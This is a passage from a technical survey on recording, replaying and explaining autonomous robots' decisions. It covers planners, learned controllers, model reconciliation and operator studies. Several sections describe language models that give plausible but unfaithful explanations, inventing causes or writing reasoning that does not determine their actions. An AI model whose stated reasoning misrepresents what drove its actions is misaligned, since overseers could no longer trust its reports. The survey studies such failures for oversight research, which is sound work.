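Connell and colleagues describe two tools for this. The SP Dashboard shows how the schedule changed through the day, down to single activities, and displays the operators' original settings alongside the diagnostic data. It can display SSIM results the same way, so operators can review both a rehearsal and the real sol in one tool.

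The other tool, AutoRML, copies the original plan and changes the times in the copy to match the latest downlink. Operators can open this "as-run" plan in COCPIT, the planning tool where they wrote the original. The engineers use the as-run plan to calculate how much power the rover should have drawn, and to give SSIM the right starting point for the next rehearsal.

If the data arrive in the middle of a sol, an as-run plan may be partly a forecast, because the telemetry includes both what has already run and the planner's prediction for the rest of the schedule. A clear line on the timeline at the time of the last record would keep people from mistaking predicted activities for completed ones.

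### The condition for replay

A decision can be written as

d = f(x, θ)

where d is the decision, x is all the information the software read, θ is the software version and its settings, and f is the calculation. Operators can recompute d if three things are true:

- f is deterministic, which means that the same x and θ always produce the same d
- they know θ
- they have an exact record of x.

They can recover the steps as well as the answer. A deterministic program starts in a state s₀, which x and θ determine completely. Each state then determines the next:

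s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ

The program reads d from the last state. A record of s₀ is therefore enough to rebuild the whole chain, however long it is.

Much of this information never has to leave the robot. Perseverance's operators wrote the plan and its engineers have the flight code, so the rover needs to send only what they could not have known, such as the temperatures, the battery estimate and which activities had finished.

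A robot that remembers things between decisions needs one more record. If mₖ is its memory before decision k, then

(dₖ, mₖ₊₁) = f(xₖ, mₖ, θ)

Operators can either receive the memory mₖ with each decision or replay every decision from the first. Replaying uses less data, but one lost packet can make every later decision impossible to reproduce. Saving the memory at regular intervals limits how many decisions a lost packet can affect. PlanSummary includes initial conditions, so operators should be able to replay one run without replaying the whole sol.

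### What breaks a replay

A small error in the inputs can change the result of a replay. Suppose the rover had rounded its battery charge to the nearest 10 watt-hours before sending it, so that 385 became 390. In the replay, the steering test and the photograph would bring the battery down to exactly 300, and the photograph would wrongly stay in the schedule because of a rounding error of about 1%. Such errors matter most in close decisions, which are often the ones that puzzle people.

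The settings have to match as well. Gaines reports that in its first year, the planner failed to schedule one activity, partly because of a flaw in the flight software. Replaying that run with a corrected version might have scheduled the activity and hidden the problem, so teams need to keep old versions. The robot can also send a fingerprint of its software and settings, a code of perhaps 32 bytes that changes if anything in them changes.

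Timing is a problem when several programs run at once. On Perseverance, the plan controller runs about once a second, alongside the planner. A planning run takes 6 seconds on average, but longer when more urgent software needs the processor. Rerunning the planner can show why the photograph was not in the schedule, but not why a scheduled drive started four minutes late, because the controller made that decision using temperatures it read later. To reproduce the controller's decision, operators would need those readings, with their times and order.

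Some path-planning programs try random routes and keep the best. Their random numbers usually come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so the robot can record the seed instead of every draw. Parallel processors can cause less obvious variation, because they may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can then change the last digits of the total. This rarely matters unless two options score almost the same.

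If an input is missing, operators can only estimate it. Castano and colleagues suggest combining the available telemetry with models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its software to calculate the most likely explanations. Their example is a spacecraft that looks for gas plumes on Triton and reports none. There may be no plumes, or the detector's threshold may be wrong. Sending every image would take too much data, but a series of results still contains useful evidence.

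With invented numbers, suppose that a working detector should report a plume on one pass in five, and that there is a 2% chance that it is not working at all. A working detector would report nothing on 15 passes in a row with a probability of 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. A broken one would certainly report nothing. The probability of a fault after 15 empty passes is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.035) ≈ 0.37

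The operators now have good reason to request one of the images, even though there is still probably no fault. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of one pass in five, which nobody would know accurately before visiting Triton. The screen should therefore show such estimates differently from measurements.

### Replaying a learned controller

The same formula describes a neural network, with θ standing for the millions or billions of numbers it learned in training. If those numbers are fixed and the robot saved the exact input, operators can usually reproduce the network's decision. But the trace is a very long list of multiplications and additions, and no line in it resembles "the photograph would leave 295 watt-hours".

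Castano and colleagues warn that, even for ordinary planners, running the exact onboard code can be more faithful than using a simplified model but much harder to interpret. With a neural network, replay is more useful for experiments than for interpretation. If a rover stopped in front of a shadow, engineers can brighten the shadow in the saved image and see whether the network still chooses to stop. This tests whether the shadow's darkness caused the stop, though the edited image may differ from real scenes in other ways that affect the network.

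Learned controllers also require the robot to record more. Their inputs are often images, which usually lose some detail in compression before they reach Earth. A person might not see the difference, but the network could give a different answer on the compressed image. If the network has a memory of earlier images, the robot has to save that memory too. If the network keeps learning in the field, its parameters θ change as it works, so the robot has to save the version used for each decision.

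### A worked data budget

In this hypothetical example, a rover has 1,000 kilobytes per sol for records of its planner's decisions. A full trace of one planning run takes 600 kilobytes, while a summary with everything needed to replay the run takes 15.

| Planning runs in the sol | Full traces | Replayable summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 kB | 75 kB |
| 16 | 9,600 kB | 240 kB |
| 55 | 33,000 kB | 825 kB |

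Full traces exceed the budget even on the quietest sol, while the summaries fit within it even on the busiest. Over a slow link of 1,000 bits per second, a realistic rate for a rover's direct link to Earth, the summaries from an average sol would take 32 minutes to send and the traces more than 21 hours.

On an average sol, the summaries leave 760 kilobytes unused, enough for one full trace. The rover could keep its traces on board for a few sols and send one if a replay doesn't match its summary. The operators would have to wait for another downlink, but only in those cases. On a sol with 55 runs, only 175 kilobytes would remain and the trace would have to wait for a quieter sol, so a team should plan for the maximum number of runs as well as the mean.

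The team should probably also have the robot use a few bytes to report why it rejected an activity, even though replay could recover the reason. Planning time is short, and the team can read a code meaning "not enough energy" as soon as the data arrive. They could then use replay only when the code is surprising or too vague.

Replay saves data only when the inputs are much smaller than the trace. Suppose the same rover has a learned navigator that makes 200 decisions during a drive, each from a pair of images totalling 2,000 kilobytes. The inputs would total 400,000 kilobytes, or 400 times the budget. Even the last pair before an unexpected stop would use two sols' budget. The rover might routinely send only the chosen path and a small map of the hazards it detected, and store the original images until someone asks for them.

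### Warning scores for a live link

Someone supervising a robot in real time has little chance to run a replay. One way to help is to have the robot condense its sensor data into a few scores. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, tested three, each between 0 and 1:

- signs of human activity, which the system calculated from personal belongings it detected
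- radiation
- noise in the robot's laser scanner, which can disable its navigation.

Sixteen university students and staff searched for victims in an outdoor arena laid out like a disaster site. The robot followed a planned route by itself, but participants could take over at any time. One victim was hidden away from the route. Participants had five minutes to find as many victims as they could and bring the robot to the end point. Throughout, they also had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images, a task that stood in for other demands on an operator's attention.

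Each participant did one trial with the scores and one without, in different layouts, and the researchers varied the order. In both trials, the screen showed the camera view, a map and the radiation readings. In the trial with the scores, a warning sounded whenever a score rose. Ruan and colleagues analysed the results of 14 people, leaving out one who refused to use the autonomous mode and one who did not follow the instructions.

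| Measure | Result with the scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to switch driving mode when the situation changed | Shorter | 0.040 |
| Workload, from a questionnaire | Lower | 0.007 |
| Trust in their own situation awareness, from a questionnaire | Higher | 0.031 |
| Victims found | No significant difference | 0.102 |
| Reaching the end point in time | No significant difference | 0.317 |
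| Accuracy in the shape task | No significant difference | 0.514 |

The scores seem to have made the work feel easier, but the study does not show that people did the job better. With only 14 participants, it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Its evidence for the differences it did find is also weak. Ruan and colleagues compared 12 measures and, because the study was exploratory, did not correct for the number of comparisons. A simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.004 (0.05 / 12), and none of the results meets that threshold.

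The faster reactions may also have come from the sound. The participants knew from their training that they should consider taking over when the situation changed, and a beep signaled when it had. A plain alarm with no scores might have worked just as well. The sound slowed some people, because they waited for the three-second warning to end before switching. Testing the scores with and without the alarm would separate the two effects.

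The trust questionnaire measured how confident people felt about their understanding of the scene, not whether that understanding was correct. If a score missed a radiation source, an operator could misjudge the scene and still feel confident about it.

These scores would suit a very poor link, because three one-byte scores sent once a second take 24 bits per second, which even a slow acoustic modem could carry. But the participants also had live video and a map at all times, so the study did not test whether the scores could replace them. The scores also belong mostly to the state tier. A laser-noise score of 0.8 is a sign that the robot's navigation may soon fail, but it does not show why the robot has just turned left. If the robot discards the laser readings after calculating the score, nobody can work out the reason later, so it should at least store the readings from the minute or so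 around each alarm.

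## Producing an explanation of a robot's decision

A replay can recover every step of a decision, but a list of those steps does little to help a geologist understand why a photograph is missing. A person or program has to pick out the steps that mattered and describe them. Crosscheck does this for activities that will not fit in a schedule. Other methods cover more kinds of decision and need different records from the robot.

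| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event trace | The beliefs, goals and rules the robot used | The belief and rule behind the choice | Decisions made outside the recorded reasoning |
| Contrast | A planner and the operator's alternative | What the alternative would have cost | Planners that never looked for the best plan |
| Model reconciliation | The robot's model and an estimate of the operator's | The facts the operator lacks | The operator's model is unknown, or the robot's is wrong |
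| Surrogate model (a simpler imitation of the robot's software) | Examples of the robot's state and behaviour | A probable reason | Hidden states that the imitation lacks |
| Language model | Logs and a question | A fluent account | Invented or misplaced causes |

### Agents that record what they believe

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses its actions from explicit statements. Its beliefs describe the agent and its surroundings, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. People write its plans in advance and specify the events that trigger them. A program can store these statements, plans and triggers, and later look up which belief led to which action.

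*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design built around such an agent. Every other part of the robot sends information to a "central executive", which contains the agent and an explainer. The agent makes the high-level decisions, and the explainer answers questions about them. The design limits neural networks to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

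Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste in steel drums and measures the radiation at each waypoint. On its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C instead. Its event trace might contain these entries:

1. Intention: go to Waypoint B.
2. New belief, from the sensors: there is an obstacle between A and B.
3. Rule: do not collide with obstacles. Intention dropped.
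4. New intention: go to Waypoint C.

An operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B. The explainer works back through the trace and answers that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B, and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could attach a picture for the operator to check.

That answer explains why the robot abandoned Waypoint B, but not why it chose Waypoint C over another waypoint or over waiting for the obstacle to move. To explain that choice, the trace would need another entry, such as a rule to go to the next waypoint on the list.

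A nuclear inspector might also ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" If the rover has never tried, the trace doesn't contain the reason. The explainer therefore has the agent do a dry run, evaluating the instruction without carrying it out. The agent finds that, according to the map, X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. An ordinary BDI agent would probably need to be modified to do dry runs.

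A dry run tests a safety rule only against the agent's present beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that some agent languages come with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of the agent's code. The checker can prove that the agent will never choose to break a rule, at least while its beliefs are correct.

The table shows how far the design would get with a range of questions about the waste store.

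| Question | Can the design answer it? |
|---|---|
| Why did you leave the route to B? | Yes, from the trace |
| Why C and not D? | Only if the trace records how the agent chose |
| Why can't you go to X? | Yes, with a dry run |
| Why did you think there was an obstacle? | Partly; it can show the sensor data but not a neural network's reasoning |
| Was there really an obstacle? | No; a person has to judge from the picture |
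| Why did you swerve at the corner? | Not if the motor controller decided alone and sent no record |
| Why must you stay that far from the drums? | Not unless the author of the rule recorded a reason |

Luckcuck and colleagues left building the system to future work, so there are no results on how well it explains a robot's decisions. The design suits robots whose important choices people can write down as plans. If a neural network chose the waypoints, the trace would show only which ones it picked.

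### Causes and contrasts

Logs can show that two things tend to happen together without showing that one causes the other. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review robot explanations using Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which has three levels:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely is y when we see x?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x), z): how likely is y if we make x happen and then see z?
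- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely would y have been if x had happened instead?

Suppose a rover stops unexpectedly on 30% of its late-afternoon drives but on only 10% of earlier ones. In the late afternoon the shadows are longer and the battery is lower, so an engineer cannot separate their effects from the logs alone. The engineer could test the effect of the shadows with an intervention, by replaying the decisions with the shadows brightened. Explaining a particular stop requires a counterfactual, which is whether the rover would have stopped on the same slope with the same battery charge but without the shadow.

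Many "why" questions imply an alternative. "Why did you stop?" may mean "instead of carrying on" or "instead of going round", and the two questions can have different answers. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the alternative into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner solves the problem again with that constraint, and the operator compares the new plan with the original.

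*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner and a question-answering assistant for a simulated lunar mission. Both were modelled on the needs of VIPER, a NASA rover that must explore each area of interest in about 24 hours. The planner's route past three drill sites took 20.15 hours. When the researchers forced it to visit the sites in another order, the route took 24.45 hours. Someone who asks "Why not in that order?" can therefore learn that it would take 4.3 hours longer and miss the deadline.

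This works well only if the planner was looking for the best plan. In the earlier example, the planner scheduled the steering test for 8 a.m. If an operator asked "Why not at noon?", comparing the two plans would show that noon was better. The true explanation is that the planner never compared the two times, and an explainer that assumed the planner had a good reason for choosing 8 a.m. would have to invent one.

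### Correcting the operator's model

An operator may be puzzled by a sensible plan because they don't know a fact about the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that an explanation should then address the difference between the robot's model and the person's. They call an account given purely in the robot's terms a "soliloquy".

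In their definition, a model M contains the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. The robot's model is Mᴿ and the human's is Mᴴ. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, or infinity if the plan would not work there, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot has a plan π* that is the cheapest in its own model. The person finds it odd because

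C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ).

An explanation is a set of corrections to Mᴴ, all consistent with Mᴿ, that produces an updated model M′ in which the plan looks closer to the best one:

C(π*, M′) − C*(M′) < C(π*, Mᴴ) − C*(Mᴴ)

The explanation is complete if the left-hand side is zero. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) makes this stricter condition part of the definition.

Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which can topple if it moves with the arm outstretched. To carry a block, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who expects it to pick up, move and put down sees one wasted action. If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 in the person's model, where 3 would be enough. The two models differ on three facts:

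1. Moving requires a tucked arm.
2. Moving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Fact 1 alone is the shortest complete explanation. Once the person knows it, the shortest plan they can think of also has four actions. But if they later learn fact 2 without fact 3, this explanation will no longer be enough. They will expect the robot's plan to fail because they will think the torso is still raised.

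Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it. In this case, a monotonic explanation needs two facts, either 1 and 3 or 2 and 3. Both pairs meet the definition equally well, though a person might prefer one. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the shortest explanation is not always unique, and that people value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

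For Zoë's scientists in the Atacama, the one missing fact was the rover's ploughing routine.

The formal method makes demanding assumptions. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the person's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can plan as well as the robot. The method also depends on finding optimal plans. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that this problem is undecidable (no algorithm can solve it in every case) for hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices with continuous quantities such as battery charge.

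A more practical danger is that the robot's model may be the wrong one. An explanation that made the scientists' model match Zoë's table of minerals in Arizona would have wrongly taught them that kaolinite forms only when hot water alters other minerals.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let the person correct the robot. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model picks out the action and the object, then checks the robot's records in this order:

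1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Can it carry out the action now after all?
3. Has it located the object in the scene?
4. Is an unmet condition blocking the action?

The system bases its explanation on the first check that answers the user's question. If the explanation is that the robot believes a drawer is open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the belief. The system doesn't need a model of everything the user knows, because it can infer the relevant part from the question.

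In simulated tests, all the system's explanations about objects missing from the robot's records were correct, but only 79% of those about unmet conditions were. Some errors came from the robot's internal names, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, a product name that the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a glossary raised the 79% to 92%. Engineers often give instruments and fault codes names that nobody else would understand, and field teams could easily fix this with a glossary too.

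A wheelchair user can see the drawer, but a remote operator usually has less information than the robot and should be slower to overrule it. Sometimes the operator and robot may have the same facts but use different criteria to decide. If a slope is 22 degrees and the robot's limit is 20, an operator who would accept 25 needs to know both the slope and the robot's limit. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the operator's and robot's limits match.

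### Asking an underwater vehicle why

The software assistant that explained a vehicle's spiralling climb as a trip to get a GPS fix is part of a line of research at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. The researchers worked with SeeByte, a company that makes autonomy software for marine vehicles, to build a chat interface called MIRIAM. According to *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), MIRIAM regularly polls the autonomy software for its status and stores the replies in a database. When an operator types a question, MIRIAM extracts the meaning, searches the database and writes an answer. The paper *MIRIAM* (2018) lists questions about the plan, past activities, arrival times and hardware faults. Most of these questions are about what is happening.

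To answer questions about a vehicle's reasons, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, had an expert watch recordings of missions and explain aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did. They turned this account into a decision tree. When an operator asks "why?", the software compares the tree with the mission so far and lists the possible reasons, each with a probability.

In one example, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, a GPS fix or a climb to the safe depth of 5 metres, both with medium confidence (between 40% and 80%). When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM has more information and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. MIRIAM can also explain why something is not happening. In another exchange, it explains that the vehicle is not getting a GPS fix because the mission does not allow one on that leg.

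Listing every possible reason for the vehicle's behavior gives a more complete explanation, but some of the reasons will be wrong. If the explanation includes only near-certain reasons, the operator may have no answer when the vehicle does something odd.

Because the tree comes from the expert, the method works with any autonomy software, even software that nobody can inspect. Its main weakness is that the tree can become outdated. If SeeByte changed the rule for GPS fixes, MIRIAM would keep giving the old reason until someone updated the tree.

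The group later had a computer learn the tree from the vehicle's behaviour. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) describes the idea, in which explanation software on shore uses whatever data the vehicles send. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test. The researchers recorded ten simulated missions, producing 5,056 records. Each record contained the vehicle's behaviour and five facts, such as the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. They trained the tree to predict one of six behaviours from these facts. The software then worked out which facts had influenced the prediction and put them into a sentence.

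The tree predicted the behaviour correctly in about 90% of the simulated records, as often as a neural network did. In a trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was right in 99% of 1,331 records.

The 99% is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the vehicles never had to hold position in the trial, a behaviour that had caused some of the errors in simulation. Most records are also easy to predict, because a vehicle does the same thing for minutes at a time. All the errors in the trial were between travelling and surveying, which Gavriilidis and colleagues attribute to data that did not fully show the change from one to the other. These errors matter because operators are most likely to ask "why?" when the behaviour changes.

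The simulations contained a clear failure of this kind. The software explained the wrong behaviour when a vehicle had started its survey but its recorded progress did not yet show this. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the tree lacked one of the vehicle's internal states.

The imitation can predict a decision correctly but for the wrong reason. The group also calculated Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. In one case the tree had used three facts, but the Shapley values attributed most of the prediction to one. Both explanations describe the imitation, and the vehicle's own software may have used something else.

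### A robot that learned from five demonstrations

A robot's decisions are harder to explain if nobody wrote its rules. In *Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments*, Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a wheeled robot to inspect an offshore platform. An operator drove it through five demonstrations with the same inspection points but different obstacle positions. The software inferred which points the operator was heading for, and the researchers used these goals to train neural networks that predict the robot's path for the next five seconds. The robot drives itself using these predictions.

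To explain a movement, the software tests which nearby objects affect the predicted path. It can also work out what would have to change for the robot to take a different path. It then fills in a template with the results and the robot's heading to produce sentences such as "Turning left to avoid a barrel".

The sensitivity test can show that the path depends on the barrel, but the words "to avoid" in that sentence come from the template. With only five demonstrations, the network might have learned to turn left at barrels because the operator happened to do so. It might then turn left even when the barrel is on the left. Moving the barrel in simulation would help settle this. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues left evaluating the explanations to future work.

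### Language models that read the logs

Language models can turn almost any record into readable prose, which appeals to teams with more logs than they have time to read. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) draws on experience of sea trials at a NATO research centre, where much of the effort goes into working out what went wrong. For example, an instrument's software may restart, the acoustic link may get worse, and the sonar that measures speed over the seabed may lose contact now and then. Each fault is manageable, but the operator needs to know which came first and which were side effects.

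Celi and colleagues think a language model could draft the sequence of events and rank the likely causes, while people and existing software keep control of the vehicle. They warn that language models have trouble with cause and time, especially when events come from several systems and some are missing. If the sonar's log reaches shore a minute late, a model that reads messages in order of arrival could mistake the cause for an effect. They argue from experience and report no trial of a language model.

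Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested HEXAR, a system for explaining a robot's decisions, on a home-assistance robot. HEXAR first chose the part of the robot most likely to be responsible, then used an explainer built for that part. They compared it with a system that gave all the logs to a single language model, and with another version that ran all the explainers and had a language model combine their answers. They set up 20 situations with known causes, such as an obstacle in the way, and varied the tasks and questions to get 180 cases.

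| Result over 180 cases | One model, all logs | All explainers combined | HEXAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the real cause | 73% | 92% | 97% |
| Included a false statement | 28% | 32% | 7% |
| Average time | 7.9 s | 10.1 s | 1.7 s |

Irrelevant material seems to account for much of the gap between the systems. In one case the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason, but the combined version also reported a nonexistent mistake in the plan. All three systems used a fairly small language model, so a stronger one might narrow the gap. Selecting the relevant material may also be harder in the field, where a fault in one part of the robot often shows up in another.

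Ho and colleagues built an assistant for their lunar planner by giving a language model tools to look up mission documents, read the planner's results, and rerun the planner under different conditions. They wrote 115 questions that a science team might ask and checked whether the data supported the claims in each answer. The assistant scored 90.9%, compared with 72.6% for the same model with the planning tools but no documents, and 26.7% with only the question.

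Another language model did the checking. Its agreement with the researchers' own labels had a kappa of 0.62, just above their cut-off of 0.6, so the exact percentages are uncertain. That uncertainty is much too small to explain the advantage of using the tools.

The assistant was reliable when it could look up a number or rerun the planner. It was inconsistent on questions such as "why does the path do Y?", which are the ones operators most need explained. When asked in different ways how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly described uncertainty as a tiebreaker.

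### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds reasonable and fits what the reader already knows. Many explanations are both, but operators can judge only whether an explanation is plausible by reading it.

A plausible explanation of a robot's decision can differ from a faithful one, as Ho and colleagues' planner shows. The planner picks ten candidate drill sites, using both their estimated scientific value and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then tries all 720 ways of visiting three of the ten and keeps the fastest feasible one. If a scientist asked why the rover would drill at those three sites, the faithful answer would be that they were the quickest three to visit from a list of promising sites. "Because they have the most ice" would also be very plausible, but a scientist who believed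 it might not think of swapping one site for a richer one nearby.

The 90.9% score measures whether the planner's results or other data supported what the assistant said, which is narrower than faithfulness in this sense. An answer could pass by correctly listing the ice at each site, even if the amount of ice did not determine the final choice.

Having a language model retell a sound explanation can also make it worse. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that the retelling can leave out causes, invent them, or read too much into them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reduces invention by giving the language model a simple, readable approximation of the robot's decision rules. The result still depends on how well the approximation matches those rules, as with the Heriot-Watt tree.

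Some newer robots write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not explain what they do. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) found that further training of self-driving models often improved the predicted path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the path did not depend closely on the text.

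Their strict definition of faithfulness uses intervention. Let o be the camera view, z the last step of the written reasoning and a the action. If someone replaces z with a different step z′, a faithful model must act on the replacement:

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

For example, if someone changes "keep to the lane" to "turn right", the model should turn right. If it stays in its lane, something other than the text determined the action. The definition is probably too strict for most robots, since exact steering also depends on the image, but the broad choice should still follow the text.

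Such interventions are often impractical, so Foutter and colleagues also trained a program to check whether the scene, the reasoning and the action are consistent. Under their definition, an inconsistent explanation cannot be faithful, but a consistent one may still be unfaithful if the model reached its decision by some process other than the stated reasoning.

### Testing an explanation of a stop

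*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests language models by comparing the inputs that most affect an answer with those the explanation mentions. Operators can do the same for a robot if they can replay its decisions:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction. "It stopped because of the slope" implies that it would have continued on a gentler slope.
2. Replay the original record and confirm that the robot's software makes the same decision.
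3. Change only the claimed cause and replay again. The decision should change.
4. Restore it, then change the inputs that the explanation leaves out. The decision should stay the same.

Suppose the rover that stopped after 22 metres recorded a slope of 17 degrees, a battery charge of 410 watt-hours and an obstacle 35 centimetres high. Its limits are a slope of 20 degrees, a charge of 300 watt-hours and an obstacle height of 30 centimetres. A language model reads the log and writes, "The rover stopped because the slope was steep and it needed to save energy for the night." The operators replay the decision with these changes:

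| Change to the record | Replayed decision |
|---|---|
| None | Stop |
| Slope reduced to 5 degrees | Stop |
| Battery raised to 500 watt-hours | Stop |
| Slope and battery both changed | Stop |
| Obstacle height reduced to 20 centimetres | Continue |

The language model's explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The software made its decision because it measured an obstacle above its height limit. If the photograph shows only a shadow there, the operators can send the rover past it. The language model's explanation might have led them to plan an unnecessary detour around a slope.

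The test can mislead if the robot had two reasons that were each sufficient. If the rover faced a 24-degree slope as well as the shadow, changing either one alone would still leave it stopped, so neither would seem to matter. When no single change makes a difference, the operators should change inputs in pairs. They should also repeat the test on many decisions, because an unreliable explainer will sometimes be right.

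If operators cannot replay the robot's decision, they can at least test the language model that explains it. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) suggests testing language models' explanations of people's choices by checking whether they hold up when the outcome is withheld, swapped or changed. The rover team could edit a copy of the log so that the rover appears to have driven on, then ask the model why it did. A good explanation would point out that the recorded obstacle should have stopped the rover. If the model instead writes that the rover continued because the slope was within limits and the battery was well charged, the team has little reason to trust its explanation of the real stop.

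## Testing whether explanations help operators

An explanation can be faithful to the robot's reasoning and still be useless to the operator because it arrives too late, uses unfamiliar terms or answers a question the operator didn't have. The only way to find out whether an explanation helps is to give operators a task and compare how well they do it with and without the explanation.

### What to measure

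| Measure | How to test it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Show a new situation and ask what the robot will do | People may spot the pattern without knowing the reason |
| Diagnosing a fault | Show a failure whose cause is known and ask for the cause | The explanation may simply contain the answer |
| Situation awareness | Freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask what is happening, what it means and what comes next | The freeze interrupts the work |
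| Timely intervention | Time the operator from the first visible sign of trouble | Someone who steps in constantly also looks fast |
| Workload | Ask for ratings of effort and time pressure, or add a second task and see whether it suffers | People may cope by neglecting part of the main job |
| Trust that matches reliability | Compare how often people rely on the robot when it is right and when it is wrong | The test needs cases in which the robot is wrong |

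Operators' intervention times can be compared only if they all face the same problems. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), every operator watched the same recorded run through a simulated tunnel until they intervened.

People's choices also show how much they trust a robot. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects, then bet on either the robot's success or a fair coin. A lost bet cost them $2, so choosing the robot suggested that they thought it had a better than 50% chance of succeeding. Once the robot succeeded, people went back to treating it as reliable, whatever kind of failure had come before. A robot that fails half the time might therefore look dependable just after it succeeds.

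A single accuracy figure can hide misplaced trust. Suppose a robot gives advice on 100 decisions and is right on 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Bad advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76 | 83 |

With explanations, the operators have mostly become more willing to agree with a robot that is usually right. This raises the total by 7, but they also accept 13 bad recommendations instead of 8. If accepting a bad recommendation can lose the robot, the change is probably for the worse.

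### "I understood it" and "I trust it"

Ratings are easy to collect, and explanations often improve them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Such ratings don't show whether people understood correctly.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with a test. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, highlighting the part that supposedly decided the class. The highlighting overlapped the part that actually decided it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer on 20 more.

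Participants' predictions were less accurate when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Participants' ratings matched their scores only when the highlighting was fully correct, so the ratings were uninformative when the explanations were faulty, which is when a team most needs a warning.

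Prediction is also an incomplete test, because some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns against relying on ratings or artificial prediction tasks to judge how people will perform in real decisions. A team should therefore ask operators for a prediction, a reason and a decision.

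Ratings still have some use, although a high rating does not prove understanding. Operators may stop reading an explanation they find confusing, and low trust can lead them to switch off a robot that works.

### Two experiments in a collapsed building

In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021), 60 people, mostly students, supervised a robot searching a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Each participant watched the robot's camera view, exchanged text messages with it and marked victims, blockages and new openings on a paper map. A researcher secretly played the robot. In each of two 20-minute missions, the robot met four blockages and four unexpected openings.

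The study compared four groups of 15 people. In the first group, the robot gave the reason for each detour without being asked and answered further questions. In the second, it explained only when asked. The third group had the same robot as the second but had practised starting conversations with it. In the fourth, the robot sent status updates but never explained anything.

Researchers at the same university, Arizona State, later ran a similar test with about 60 people and a robot that sometimes stopped working. Participants had a minute to identify the cause, such as a low battery or a blocked doorway. Some could ask the robot any question about the mission, some had status icons and a live map, some had both, and a baseline group could ask only where the robot was.

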